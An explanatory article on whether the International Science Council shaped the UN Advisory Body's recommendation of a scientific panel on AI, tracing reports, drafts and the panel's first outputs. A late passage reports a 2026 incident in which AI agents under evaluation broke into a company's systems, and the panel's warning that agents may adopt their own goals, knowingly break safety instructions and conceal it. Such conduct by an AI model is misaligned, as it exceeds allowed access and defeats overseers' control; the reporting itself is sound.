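# The International Science Council and the UN High-Level Advisory Body on AI

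## The two organisations and the question between them

The High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the Advisory Body) was a group of experts that the United Nations Secretary-General, António Guterres, convened in October 2023 to recommend how countries should govern AI together. Its final report, the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), was published in September 2024. It made seven recommendations, and the first was to create an independent international scientific panel on AI. The International Science Council (ISC), the main worldwide federation of science organisations, was working out its own position on AI in the same months. It had been trying since at least 2021 to get the UN to make more use of scientists. Did the ISC bring the panel about?

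The resemblance between what the ISC wanted and what the Advisory Body recommended can't settle whether the ISC deserves credit, because a federation of scientists will almost always favour asking scientists, and plenty of other people favoured it too. Crediting the ISC would require some sign that it asked for a panel in particular, and that the request reached the people writing the report while they could still act on it.

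### The International Science Council

The ISC formed in 2018, when the International Council for Science, which mainly represented the natural sciences, merged with the International Social Science Council. In *Launch of the Fellowship of the International Science Council*, ISC president Peter Gluckman (2022) described the merger as overdue and as a recognition that science needed a clearer and louder voice in public affairs.

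The International Science Council (ISC) has about 250 member organisations. Its *2023 Intake of ISC Fellows* (2023) counts 40 international unions and associations, each covering a discipline, and more than 140 national and regional bodies such as academies and research councils. In 2023 the ISC took in about €6.3 million, of which €2.9 million came from members' dues and €2.8 million from outside funders. The French state provides €100,000 a year and a rent-free building in Paris, where the secretariat had between 20 and 26 staff over the relevant period.

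In 2021 the International Science Council's members adopted a strategy for working with the UN and other intergovernmental organisations. The ISC's *Activity and Achievement Report* (2025), which covers October 2021 to December 2024, lists the strategy's 13 recommendations and the progress on each. Several are internal, such as mapping the members' expertise and training them to brief officials. Others concern the UN directly. The ISC was to support the return of the Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, encourage a coalition of countries that would champion science in decision-making, seek Permanent Observer status at the General Assembly, and set up a liaison in New York.

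The liaison started in 2023 and had to get to know the Permanent Missions (member states' embassies to the UN) and the UN's agencies. The same year, the ISC created a Global Policy Unit in its secretariat. It did both because it believed that governments don't always see what science could contribute and so don't ask for it. The ISC therefore had to build demand for advice as well as supply it. The liaison post and the unit were both new when Guterres formed the Advisory Body that October.

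None of the 13 recommendations mentions AI. The one on intergovernmental scientific mechanisms concerns existing mechanisms, for which the ISC puts forward experts from its membership. The ISC did have some experience with new ones. In 2023 it sent a written contribution to the working group designing a science–policy panel on chemicals, waste and pollution. Governments at the UN Environment Assembly had already decided that there should be such a panel, so the ISC was advising on its design and did not have to persuade anyone to create it.

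AI was also one subject among many for a small staff. The International Science Council report has eleven entries on its work in intergovernmental policy-making, including plastic pollution, water, disaster risk, small island states and the Biological Weapons Convention. None is specifically about AI. The ISC's AI papers are under a different heading, on science and technology in the digital era. They include the checklist for evaluating new technologies (the ISC framework) that the ISC issued in October 2023.

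The ISC's account of its own influence warrants some caution. In its activity report, written for its members just before their General Assembly, the ISC claims major progress on all 13 recommendations, yet it describes Permanent Observer status only as "a potential long-term goal". It also credits itself with having "inspired" the Group of Friends on Science for Action, an informal group of UN member states that Belgium, India and South Africa co-chair. It is easy to verify that the ISC runs the group's secretariat jointly with UNESCO, but harder to verify that it inspired the group, and the same difficulty arises with the AI panel.

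### The Advisory Body

The idea of an advisory body on AI goes back to the Secretary-General's 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, but Guterres did not act on it until three years later. The terms of reference, reprinted in the United Nations final report, provided for 38 members from governments, companies, civil society and academia, plus a secretary. Guterres chose the members from member states' nominations and a public call for candidates. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, then Spain's state secretary for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika of Google.

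All of the body's members served in a personal capacity. They did not speak for any ministry or company that employed them, and no organisation, including the ISC, could hold a seat. The final report says it represents a majority consensus, so members did not have to agree with every point in it. Influence is hard to trace because the report does not record who proposed the panel or who argued against it.

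A small secretariat in the Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology supported the work, using donor money from outside the UN's regular budget. The Envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, was the Advisory Body's secretary. His office surveyed 348 experts on AI risks in May 2024, and its staff travelled to China, Brussels and Paris that spring for the consultations. Outside organisations that wanted to be heard therefore had good reason to know this office as well as the members.

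The terms of reference called for two reports. The first, due by 31 December 2023, was to analyse the options for governing AI internationally. The second, due by 31 August 2024 after feedback on the first, could make detailed recommendations on "the functions, form, and timelines for a new international agency". Members were also to consult widely and avoid duplicating work already under way in other forums.

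They do not mention a scientific panel, and Guterres asked about an agency. The idea of a panel must therefore have come from the members, the secretariat or somebody they heard from. The ISC could have been the source, but this is not evidence that it was.

### Did anyone belong to both?

The simplest route would be a person who served in both organisations. Annex A of the United Nations final report names the advisory body's 38 members and Gill. None of these 39 people sat on the ISC's 15-member Governing Board, which served from October 2021 to January 2025, or on any of the four standing committees that began work in mid-2022.

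The ISC's Fellows are a larger group. The Fellowship is the ISC's highest honour for individuals, and the ISC counts Fellows among its ambassadors. It appointed 66 Fellows in June 2022, 57 more and three honorary Fellows that December, and about 100 in December 2023. The December 2023 list includes no Advisory Body member. The ISC's directory of all Fellows, *ISC Fellows*, has no entry for Virginia Dignum, Arisa Ema, Mohamed Farahat, Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, Marietje Schaake or Sharad Sharma. Some of the other 33 people on the Annex A list could still be among the Fellows appointed in 2022. Such an overlap would prove little, because a Fellowship is an honour that carries no instructions and the Advisory Body's members served as individuals.

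One person connects the two organisations. Philip Thigo, a member of the Advisory Body, also appears on the steering group of the Coalition for Digital Environmental Sustainability (CODES), of which the ISC is a founding co-champion. The International Science Council report lists him under the Office of the Deputy President of Kenya, in the same group of seven as Vanessa McBride of the ISC. The list gives no dates for either of them, so they may not have served together while the Advisory Body was at work. If they did, the ISC knew someone on the Advisory Body, but a shared committee on digital technology and the environment is weak evidence that the two ever discussed a scientific panel.

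### What a scientific assessment is

In a scientific assessment, appointed experts review the evidence on a subject and report to governments what researchers know, what they dispute and what nobody knows yet. The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up in 1988. The IPCC reviews published research rather than doing its own, and uses fixed terms to state how far the evidence supports each conclusion. For example, "very likely" means a probability of at least 90 per cent.

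Governments take part at both the start and the end of the process. They elect a Bureau of scientists to lead each cycle of reports. Governments and accredited observer organisations then nominate authors, and the Bureau's members for each working group choose among the nominees, aiming for a balance of disciplines and regions. The IPCC does not pay the authors. They write successive drafts, which outside experts review first and governments review later. Finally, delegates from the member governments meet with the lead authors and approve the summary for policy-makers line by line, by consensus. The delegates accept the long underlying chapters as a whole, without negotiating their wording.

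The IPCC process is slow, and its sixth assessment cycle ran from 2015 to 2023. The time allows governments to approve each sentence of a summary, which makes it hard for them to dismiss it afterwards. Eight years would be far too long for AI, because the systems under review would be out of use long before the summary appeared. The Advisory Body asked for a yearly report.

The UN body still took the IPCC as a model. In its review of older institutions, the United Nations final report concludes that countries need a shared scientific understanding of a problem before they will accept a common policy on it. It credits the IPCC with building that understanding for climate change, making cooperation easier and steering the UN climate conferences towards concrete policy, "although not without challenges".

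The ISC has long been part of this system. It nominates experts from its membership for the IPCC and for the equivalent body on biodiversity, and it co-sponsors the World Climate Research Programme. So the ISC could be expected to like the model and to gain from a new panel that needed nominees.

But people who want more science in policy may not all want an assessment. The ISC framework is a checklist of headings that an official works through to consider what a technology might mean for their own country. Two officials can use it and reach opposite conclusions, and nobody has to reconcile them. In an assessment, one body of experts reconciles the evidence and publishes a single account for every government.

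An advisory board answers to whoever appointed it. The Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board advises the UN's leadership on scientific questions across many fields. The ISC supported the board's return and joined its network of scientific institutions in 2023. The Advisory Body on AI was also an advisory board, but it had a single subject and a fixed term. Its members could recommend what they thought best, whereas IPCC authors do not tell governments which policy to adopt.

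The final report describes a regulator for AI that might have the power to monitor dangerous systems, investigate incidents and verify that states keep their obligations. One comparison is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear activities under comprehensive safeguards agreements with 182 states. The members decided against recommending such an agency for now. They named developments that might change the answer, including AI systems that nobody can control or contain, systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state, and signs of "superintelligence". They argued that waiting for such a threat to emerge could make any response too late, and that continued scientific assessments and policy dialogue would keep the world from being surprised. They suggested that the scientific panel commission research on the question.

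Guterres had asked the Advisory Body about an agency. Its members thought one premature, and a panel gave them a way to keep watch in the meantime. The panel may have originated in this reasoning, independently of the ISC, though the report doesn't say that it did. Evidence for an ISC origin would have to show that the ISC wanted an IPCC-style body for AI. Showing that it wanted governments to evaluate AI carefully, or to consult scientists more often, wouldn't be enough.

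### October 2023 to September 2024

The ISC published its framework in the month the Advisory Body was formed, about two months before the interim report. It published its revised guide four months after the interim report, midway through the consultations, so the guide could have affected only the final report.

- **23 October 2023.** The ISC publishes its framework as a discussion paper.
- **October 2023.** Guterres forms the Advisory Body.
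- **21 December 2023.** The Advisory Body publishes its interim report, ten days before the deadline, and opens it to public comment.
- **8 January 2024.** It consults the Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board. A presentation to member states follows on 12 January.
- **28 February 2024.** The consultations include a Royal Society workshop on international AI governance.
- **27 March 2024.** The ISC publishes a working paper on how countries are preparing their research systems for AI.
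- **29 March to 24 May 2024.** The Advisory Body holds 19 "deep dives", expert sessions on subjects from education to peace and security.
- **17 April 2024.** The ISC publishes the revised framework as a guide for policy-makers.
- **29 to 31 May 2024.** The AI for Good summit closes a list of 47 consultation engagements that began on 5 January.
- **31 August 2024.** The deadline for the second report falls.
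- **September 2024.** The Advisory Body publishes its final report. UN member states adopt the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that commits them to a scientific panel on AI.

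## What the ISC proposed on AI and how it reached the Advisory Body

The ISC's proposal on AI was a checklist for evaluating new technologies. The ISC had first considered running a scientific assessment of AI but decided against it. That decision matters more than anything on the checklist when judging who deserves credit for the panel.

In 2023, the International Science Council (ISC) issued *A framework for evaluating rapidly developing digital and related technologies* as a discussion paper and asked for feedback. Peter Gluckman and Hema Sridhar drafted this first version. Sridhar, then a research fellow at the University of Auckland, had been chief scientist at New Zealand's Ministry of Defence.

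### From principles to a checklist

By 2023 UNESCO, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission had all issued high-level principles for AI. Gluckman and Sridhar thought that officials had little to help them turn these principles into regulation. An official may agree that AI should be fair but not know what to look at when a company offers a diagnostic system to the country's hospitals. They called this an "ontological gap", meaning the lack of an agreed list of things that a regulator might need to consider.

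They also thought that industry and the major technological powers dominated the debate, and that many claims for and against AI were exaggerated and hard to check. They favoured a fairly cautious approach, because companies release AI systems soon after developing them and some properties may only become apparent after release. They argued that the ISC, with natural and social scientists from all over the world, was well placed to give independent advice.

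Their checklist has 66 criteria, most with at least one question for the user to answer. The criteria cover wellbeing (of individuals, society and civic life), trade and the economy, the environment, geopolitics, and the technology itself. Twenty-seven are technical and concern a system's data, model and tasks. The only environmental criterion is whether the system uses more energy and resources than it saves. Gluckman and Sridhar gave no criterion priority and wanted users to examine all of them.

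Much of this was older than the 2023 debate about AI. One source was a 2018 report on digital wellbeing that Gluckman co-wrote for the International Network for Governmental Science Advice (INGSA). The other was the OECD's 2022 framework for classifying AI systems, which has similar headings for economic context, data, model and task. Gluckman and Sridhar considered both too narrow for the purpose and added criteria from elsewhere.

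### What the April 2024 guide added

Gluckman and Sridhar also drafted the revised version, the ISC's *A guide for policy-makers* (2024), which it launched around an OECD meeting of science ministers. Ten of the guide's 74 criteria are new, including the misuse of Indigenous knowledge, damage to research integrity and trust in science, military uses of civilian technology, the source of a system's energy, and conflicting national regulations that hinder cooperation. The revision no longer has separate headings for equity and for trade agreements, but it has a new one for digital inequalities.

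The guide also suggests that governments could use the checklist to set risk thresholds for AI in their own agencies, structure a public discussion, or scan for emerging risks. In discussing emerging risks, the ISC remarked that the risk categories in the Advisory Body's interim report were "broadly aligned" with its own. This shows that the ISC had read the interim report, but not that anyone on the Advisory Body had read the ISC framework, and two lists this broad would probably overlap anyway.

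The 2023 paper included a plan for an expert working group to develop the framework if the response justified it. The guide does not mention such a group. The ISC reported strong support from experts and policy-makers, made the changes described above and released the revised framework.

### Disinformation as an example

The ISC gave disinformation as an example of a problem that belongs in several categories. Suppose an official has to advise an election commission about a new AI system that writes political posts and makes realistic images.

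She might start with the effects on individuals, where the questions include whether the system could spread disinformation, manipulate people's values or make false claims of expertise, and whether people would find it harder to protect their reputations. Under society, she would consider whether the usual ways of telling what is true still work. Under civic life, she would look at trust in the news media, political polarisation, and whether anyone could identify the person or organisation responsible for a harmful result. Under geopolitics, she would consider governments and other groups that might use the system to undermine social cohesion and democracy. The technical criteria include watermarks that confirm where data came from, the degree of human oversight, and the availability of standards for evaluating the system's output.

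The checklist could help officials notice problems they had missed. An official who had thought only about foreign interference might realise that she also had no way to hold anyone accountable for a fake made at home. But she would still have to answer every question herself. The checklist has no figures on how much disinformation such systems produce or how many people believe it. It also has no threshold at which the risk becomes unacceptable, and no method for weighing lost trust in the media against, say, the benefit to small parties that can't afford a design team.

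Some commenters on the 2023 paper suggested adding case studies. The ISC declined because these would take a lot of work and might narrow people's idea of what the framework was for. It thought policy-makers should test the framework themselves, with experts who knew their country. That is a reasonable choice for a tool meant to work anywhere, but it left the main work of a scientific assessment to others.

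### The decision not to run an assessment

In the 2023 paper, the International Science Council (ISC) describes months of discussion, "including the consideration of a non-governmental assessment process", before it concluded that a checklist would be its most useful contribution. It wrote that the outputs "would not act as an assessment body". Governments, the UN and others could build on the checklist in any assessment they developed and use it "during any formal assessment process that emerges".

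The ISC had therefore thought about assessing AI before the Advisory Body existed, which is the best evidence in the paper for an ISC role in the idea of a panel. However, it had considered a process outside government, while the panel that the Advisory Body later recommended was to be under UN auspices, with member states among its main audiences. The ISC also decided against the non-governmental process, and the only reason it gave was that a checklist would be more useful. Limited money and staff may have influenced the decision, since a small secretariat would have struggled to regularly assess a field that changes every month, but this is a guess.

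The ISC allowed for the possibility of a formal assessment but did not call on governments or the UN to set one up. The passage is compatible with a more generous reading, that the ISC stood aside because it expected governments to create an assessment and thought an official one would carry more weight. But an organisation that wanted a panel would have had good reason to call for one in a paper on how to evaluate AI.

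In April 2024, the International Science Council had another opportunity to address regular assessment of AI. By then the Advisory Body's members had included such assessment among the functions of global governance, according to the UN press release on their interim report. The Council cited the interim report for its categories of risk but did not comment on the proposed assessment. It repeated its own decision in nearly the same words, except that it had earlier offered to "produce and maintain" the framework and now offered only to "produce" it. In a footnote, it cited a 2023 newspaper article that urged the G20 to set up a panel on technological change, but only to support a point about AI's risks.

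### Gill and Bengio

The clearest personal link between the two organisations was Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's technology envoy. Gluckman and Sridhar thank him in the 2023 paper as one of the people they consulted. Guterres convened the Advisory Body on 26 October 2023, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, three days after the ISC published the paper.

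So there is a record of Gill, the Advisory Body's future secretary, discussing AI with the ISC before the body began, early enough that the contact could have affected even the interim report. But the subject was the checklist. Gluckman and Sridhar record that the people they consulted generally endorsed the checklist approach and stressed that the ISC should act in good time. If Gill learned anything from them about assessments, it was probably that the ISC didn't plan to run one. They had also approached him for advice, so any influence may have gone from Gill to the ISC.

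The ISC thanked Gill again in April 2024, when he was the Advisory Body's secretary. Its thanks cover both versions of the framework, and the list of names is almost the same as before. Gill may have commented on the revision, or the ISC may have carried his name over.

Gluckman and Sridhar also thank Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher at the Université de Montréal, whom they describe as a member of the Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board. Bengio was not on the Advisory Body, but he could have spoken to its members, who consulted the Scientific Advisory Board in January 2024 and visited Mila, the Montreal AI institute he founded, in February. Gluckman and Sridhar also thank two staff of the Royal Society, an ISC member, and the Advisory Body's consultations included a Royal Society workshop in February. Someone might have brought up the ISC's work at any of these meetings, but there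 is no record that anyone did.

The International Science Council (ISC) also met Guterres, through a delegation it sent to the UN's 2023 forum on the Sustainable Development Goals a few months before he formed the Advisory Body. They discussed how science could better support multilateral cooperation. The ISC doesn't report that they discussed AI.

### The feedback from CODES

The only documented submission linking the ISC to the Advisory Body came from CODES, a coalition on digital technology and the environment that the ISC helped to found. The ISC described CODES as a flagship initiative of 2021. The coalition worked closely with the technology envoy's office, so it probably had little trouble getting its comments to the Advisory Body's secretariat.

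In its activity report, the International Science Council (ISC) records two written submissions by CODES to the Global Digital Compact and others to "side processes like the AI Advisory Body". The CODES community sent the Advisory Body feedback on its interim report, which the United Nations had invited anyone to comment on through an online form by 31 March 2024. This was the most direct channel to the Advisory Body, but the ISC does not report what CODES asked for.

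The coalition's other work suggests what its comments were probably about. Its main statement is CODES's *Action Plan for a Sustainable Planet in the Digital Age* (2022), which it also submitted as input to the Compact. The aims of the plan's nine initiatives include reducing the environmental footprint of digital technology and developing digital tools for sustainable development. Similar comments on AI would have dealt with its energy use or its use in environmental work. CODES might also have asked for a scientific panel, but nothing in the ISC's description suggests that it did. Any such request would have been only partly the ISC's, because the coalition has more than 2,000 participants and its founders include two UN agencies, a German government agency and a Kenyan ministry.

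The ISC reports that the CODES coalition's messages on digital sustainability are "well reflected" in the final Compact, but it makes no similar claim about the Advisory Body's report. In a September 2024 presentation, which the ISC published, CODES also counted its written and oral contributions to the Compact among its achievements but left out the Advisory Body.

The feedback also came too late to be the source of the idea, because CODES was responding to the interim report, in which the Advisory Body's members had already included regular assessment. At most, the feedback could have encouraged them to go further or affected the design.

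### The Scientific Advisory Board

The ISC might also have reached the Advisory Body through the Scientific Advisory Board, whose network of institutions it had joined. Members of the network advise the board but do not sit on it. The ISC was one of many members, which also include INGSA, the Global Young Academy and other organisations with ties to the ISC.

The International Science Council says it took part in network meetings, worked on a statement about trust in science, and advised the Secretary-General's office on horizon scanning and on priorities for science in policy. None of the contributions it lists is about AI. In its final report, the United Nations gives only the board's name, the date and the word "Global" for the Advisory Body's January consultation with the board. To promote a panel by this route, the ISC would have had to persuade the board, and the board would have had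 to persuade the Advisory Body. This could have happened, but both steps are inferences.

### The Pact for the Future

The ISC made detailed requests to the UN in its own name while the Advisory Body was at work. Its *Pact for the Future* (2023) is a submission on the agreement that member states were preparing for September 2024, to which they later annexed the Global Digital Compact. The ISC dated the submission 31 December 2023, ten days after the Advisory Body's interim report appeared, and revised it in February.

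The seven-page submission mentions AI once in its main text. In the chapter on peace and security, the ISC names AI and synthetic biology as examples of fast-developing technologies with little oversight and large potential for both misuse and benefit. It wants scientists and policy-makers to discuss them, and cites its own framework in a note. It then asks member states to emphasise the importance of involving scientists "to identify and assess risks and benefits to peace and security" from new technologies. This is the closest the ISC came to requesting an assessment of AI, but the request concerns technology in general and does not propose a body to do the assessing.

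The ISC did propose institutions when it wanted them. In the chapter on global governance, it asks for a permanent arrangement for bringing science into the General Assembly. The options it lists include a regular exchange between scientists and governments during the Assembly's high-level week, expert briefings during negotiations, and a call for scientific evidence before each session. None of the options is a panel on AI. The chapter on science, technology and digital cooperation, where such a panel would have fitted best, doesn't mention AI.

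The ISC may have left AI to the Compact, which member states were negotiating separately and where CODES was active. The ISC also helped scientists engage with the African Group of member states on AI. They may have discussed a panel, though the ISC doesn't report it. Still, the Pact submission is the fullest statement of what the ISC wanted from the UN at the time, which was better use of science across all of the UN's work.

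### A submission in the ISC's own name

No submission to the Advisory Body in the ISC's own name has been found. The ISC could easily have sent one, since the online form was open to any organisation. The OECD (2024) published its input to the Advisory Body under its own name on 31 March, the deadline, after the secretariat asked for it. The ISC's activity report credits CODES with the feedback to the Advisory Body, although the ISC elsewhere lists its own submissions on the Pact, on future generations and on a panel for chemicals and waste. The ISC also names some of the experts it successfully nominated to UN processes, and none of those nominations was to the Advisory Body.

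The ISC does not appear in either of the annexes on consultations in the UN's final report. Annex C lists the consultation engagements, whose hosts included the World Economic Forum, the Inter-Parliamentary Union and the Moscow State Institute of International Relations. Neither annex includes written submissions, so the ISC could have sent one without appearing there. Annex D lists the deep dives only by subject and date, so scientists from the ISC's network may have attended some of them without being named. The subjects included agriculture, children, faith, gender and technical standards, but no session was specifically about scientific advice or how to assess AI.

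## How the scientific panel took shape, from interim report to UN body

The Advisory Body's members, already thinking of the IPCC, proposed regular scientific assessments of AI in December 2023, about two months after Guterres formed the group. By April 2024, UN member states had a draft agreement that would create a panel. The Advisory Body published its final report in September 2024.

### The interim report's seven functions

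The UN AI Advisory Body's *Interim Report* (2023) listed seven functions that international governance of AI should perform. The first was to assess regularly where AI was heading and what it would mean. The others were to make different countries' rules compatible; harmonise safety and technical standards; help countries develop and use AI; pool talent, data and computing power; monitor risks and respond to emergencies; and hold governments and companies to agreed norms. The report left open whether one institution or several should perform them.

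On the first function, they wrote that there was "no authoritative institutionalized function for independent, inclusive, multidisciplinary assessments" of AI's future. They wanted an expert-led process "in a manner similar to the IPCC", but much faster, with findings perhaps every six months. They also wanted arrangements with AI companies to give researchers access to information. The work would include reporting on cross-border risks and rating existing and upcoming AI models from low risk to "untenable".

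The interim report included the IPCC model but no panel as such. It also suggests why assessment came first. The members arranged the functions by how "hard" an institution each would need, and put building scientific consensus at the soft end, which required the least from governments. They thought assessments could be running within 6 to 12 months, whereas enforcement and verification would take more than three years.

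They also described their own group as "in a way the start of such an experts-led process", which now needed proper funding and a permanent home. The ISC might have encouraged them, but the interim report can be explained without its influence, because a committee of experts could easily have thought of proposing a permanent one.

### The panel in the Global Digital Compact

The first draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), known as the zero draft and dated 1 April 2024, would commit member states to establishing an "International Scientific Panel on AI" under UN auspices. The panel would assess risks and opportunities, report every six months, give early warning where necessary, and help develop common definitions and methods of assessment. The General Assembly would settle the details later.

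The diplomats leading the negotiations presented this draft to member states on 5 April and scheduled the first reading to start a week later, according to IISD's *Global Digital Compact Zero Draft Outlines Objectives, Ways to Achieve Them* (2024). The South Centre (2024), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, welcomed the panel that month as a timely way to track AI developments worldwide.

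The drafters probably took the idea from the interim report. Both texts have the six-month interval, which is unusually short for a scientific assessment. The wording is even closer in the first revision, available in Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* (2024), where states would "assess the future directions and implications of AI and emerging technologies", almost the same words as the interim report's heading for its first function.

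The dates also weaken the case that the ISC's later work influenced the panel. The ISC launched its revised guide on 17 April, more than two weeks after the panel appeared in the draft. Comments on the interim report, including those from CODES, were due the day before the date on the zero draft. CODES also made submissions to the Compact itself and could have asked for a panel in them, but its known priorities were environmental.

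The panel stayed in the Compact through several rounds of negotiation, but the drafts described it in less and less detail. Sweden and Zambia, which led the talks, released the first revision on 15 May, as Digital Watch reported in *Revised version of Global Digital Compact draft made available* (2024). They extended the panel's subject to "AI and Emerging Technologies" and dropped the six-month interval and the early warnings. The second revision limited the subject to AI again and dropped the work on definitions and methods, according to Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available*. States adopted the Compact on 22 September 2024.

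Governments had therefore been negotiating over a panel for months when the Advisory Body formally recommended one in its final report. Minkara, in a text for the UN Information Center in Washington, calls the panel the "direct product" of an Advisory Body recommendation. That is fair if it covers the interim report too, since the negotiations began before the final report came out.

### Recommendation 1

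The final report still mattered, because its authors described a panel in much more detail than the Compact's drafters had. In Recommendation 1, the United Nations advisory body called for an independent panel of experts from many disciplines, who would serve as individuals and on a voluntary basis. They would produce:

- an annual report on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, showing where scientists agree and where they need more research
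- quarterly digests on how AI could help achieve the Sustainable Development Goals, especially in neglected areas of public interest
- ad hoc reports on emerging issues, in particular new risks and significant gaps in governance

The panel would start with 30 to 50 members and run for an initial three to five years. Governments could nominate people and individuals could put themselves forward, much as they had for the Advisory Body. A steering committee would draw up the research agenda and oversee resource allocation. A new AI office in the UN Secretariat and agencies such as UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) would support the panel.

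The members also wanted governments to use the panel's results, so they recommended a twice-yearly policy dialogue at the UN where governments and others could discuss its reports. They compared the link between the panel and the dialogue to the one between the IPCC and the UN climate conferences. An annual survey of risks would help set the dialogue's agenda.

The members' main argument was that knowledge of AI is unevenly shared. Companies with expensive AI laboratories know far more about the technology than the rest of the world does. There is also so much material about AI that people struggle to tell hype from reality, which the members thought could favour the big companies and disadvantage policy-makers and the public. The cost of computing had helped to move basic research into companies, where financial interests might steer it. Scientists in different countries also shared too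 little, so governments could misjudge each other.

The case for putting the panel in the UN was that other efforts left most countries out. The members looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including those of the G7 and the OECD. Seven countries had joined all of them and 118 had joined none.

A panel could do a lot for those 118 countries by giving their officials the same summary of the research as everyone else. It could do much less to inform governments about what companies don't publish, because it would rely mostly on published work. The members did not expect it to conduct its own research, and the interim report's arrangements for access to company information had been reduced to a general hope that companies would share more.

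The members named four precedents: the IPCC, its counterpart on biodiversity, the UN's committee on atomic radiation and the Scientific Committee on Antarctic Research. The Antarctic committee is an ISC body, but the members listed it without comment, and they thought none of the four was suitable to copy directly.

### What the General Assembly adopted

The talks on the panel's terms of reference began in January 2025 and went through a zero draft and four revisions, according to the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*. Costa Rica and Spain led the talks. The UN General Assembly adopted the resulting resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), by consensus on 26 August 2025.

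| | Interim report, December 2023 | Compact zero draft, April 2024 | Final report, September 2024 | Resolution, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Main output** | Findings about every six months | Report every six months | Annual report | Annual report |
| **Other output** | Risk ratings of AI models | Early warnings, shared definitions and methods | Quarterly digests, ad hoc reports | Thematic briefs |
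| **Members** | Not specified | Not specified | 30 to 50 | 40 |
| **Term** | Not specified | Not specified | 3 to 5 years | 3 years |
| **Policy forum** | Not specified | Annual dialogue | Twice-yearly dialogue | Annual dialogue |

The panel's size (40 people), term (three years) and yearly report all fit Recommendation 1 of the final report, and none of them was in the Compact's zero draft. The negotiators therefore probably worked from the final report, though that size and term are also ordinary for a UN committee.

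They dropped the quarterly digests and the steering committee. The thematic briefs can replace the ad hoc reports, since the panel may issue briefs whenever it thinks they are necessary. Instead of creating an AI office, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to find staff within existing resources and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to donate. It also gave itself the power to appoint the members from a list the Secretary-General draws up after an open call. No more than two members may have the same nationality or employer.

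The Assembly also required the panel's reports to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and barred it from dealing with military AI. Negotiators wrote the military exclusion into the third revision in June 2025, as Digital Watch noted in *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). The ISC had asked for scientists to help assess what new technologies mean for peace and security, but much of that subject is now outside the panel's mandate.

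### The members and their first reports

The open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed the candidates. Guterres announced his 40 choices on 4 February 2026, and the Assembly voted to appoint them for a term that started on 12 February.

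The panel's 19 women and 21 men come from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, and IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) also lists members from Burkina Faso, Iran, Israel, Russia and Saint Kitts and Nevis. At their first meeting, on 3 March, the members elected Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

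The panel had four months before its first deadline, the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. On 1 July it published a preliminary report with findings in seven areas, from AI science to child safety. The main warning in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* is that safeguards can't keep up with AI's growing capabilities. The report also describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to act but may be too late if they wait until it is clear. In a statement quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio said science can't currently guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm.

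Delegations from 163 countries came to the Dialogue, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026), so the report had the near-universal audience that the Advisory Body wanted. The next annual report is due for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

Before then, on 21 September, the panel released its first thematic brief. It covered an incident over the summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the panel's press release on the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026 Incident* (2026), Bengio said that three conditions for losing control of AI had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it.

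The panel thought the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring. Within months, it had produced something very close to the ad hoc report on a new risk described in Recommendation 1.

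### The dispute over independence

A week after the preliminary report came out, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) argued that readers could not judge how independent the panel was. Virginia Dignum had helped recommend the panel as a member of the Advisory Body. She and her co-authors work at the AI Policy Lab at Umeå University in Sweden.

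Some of their objections concern money and personal interests. The panel named Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as its funders, but gave no amounts or conditions and published no declarations of its members' interests. Tucker and colleagues stressed that this was not evidence of capture. They wanted published declarations, a standing committee on conflicts of interest, and pooled funding so that no single donor's money pays for a particular report.

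They also objected to how the panel reached its conclusions. The panel presented a broad consensus and noted only that no member endorsed every point, without showing where members disagreed. (The Advisory Body had used a similar formula in its own final report.) It gave more space to advanced AI and catastrophic risk than to the harms and inequalities that existing systems cause, and didn't explain why. It also relied heavily on developers' evidence for its claims about what AI can do, even though it warned that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems.

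Better disclosure would not solve the problem with developers' evidence. The Assembly told the panel to synthesise "existing research" and gave it no right to information from companies. If companies produce most of the research on advanced AI, the panel has to either use that research or omit the subject. It could at least explain how it takes the source into account, as Tucker and colleagues asked.

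The panel is not known to have replied directly, but the United Nations had addressed some of the same questions in its FAQ before the article appeared. According to the FAQ, members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and the panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". The lack of UN review largely answers one concern in the article, that governments might filter the panel's reports as they do the IPCC's summaries. These rules don't meet the requests for published declarations and donation amounts, or explain how the panel chose its priorities.

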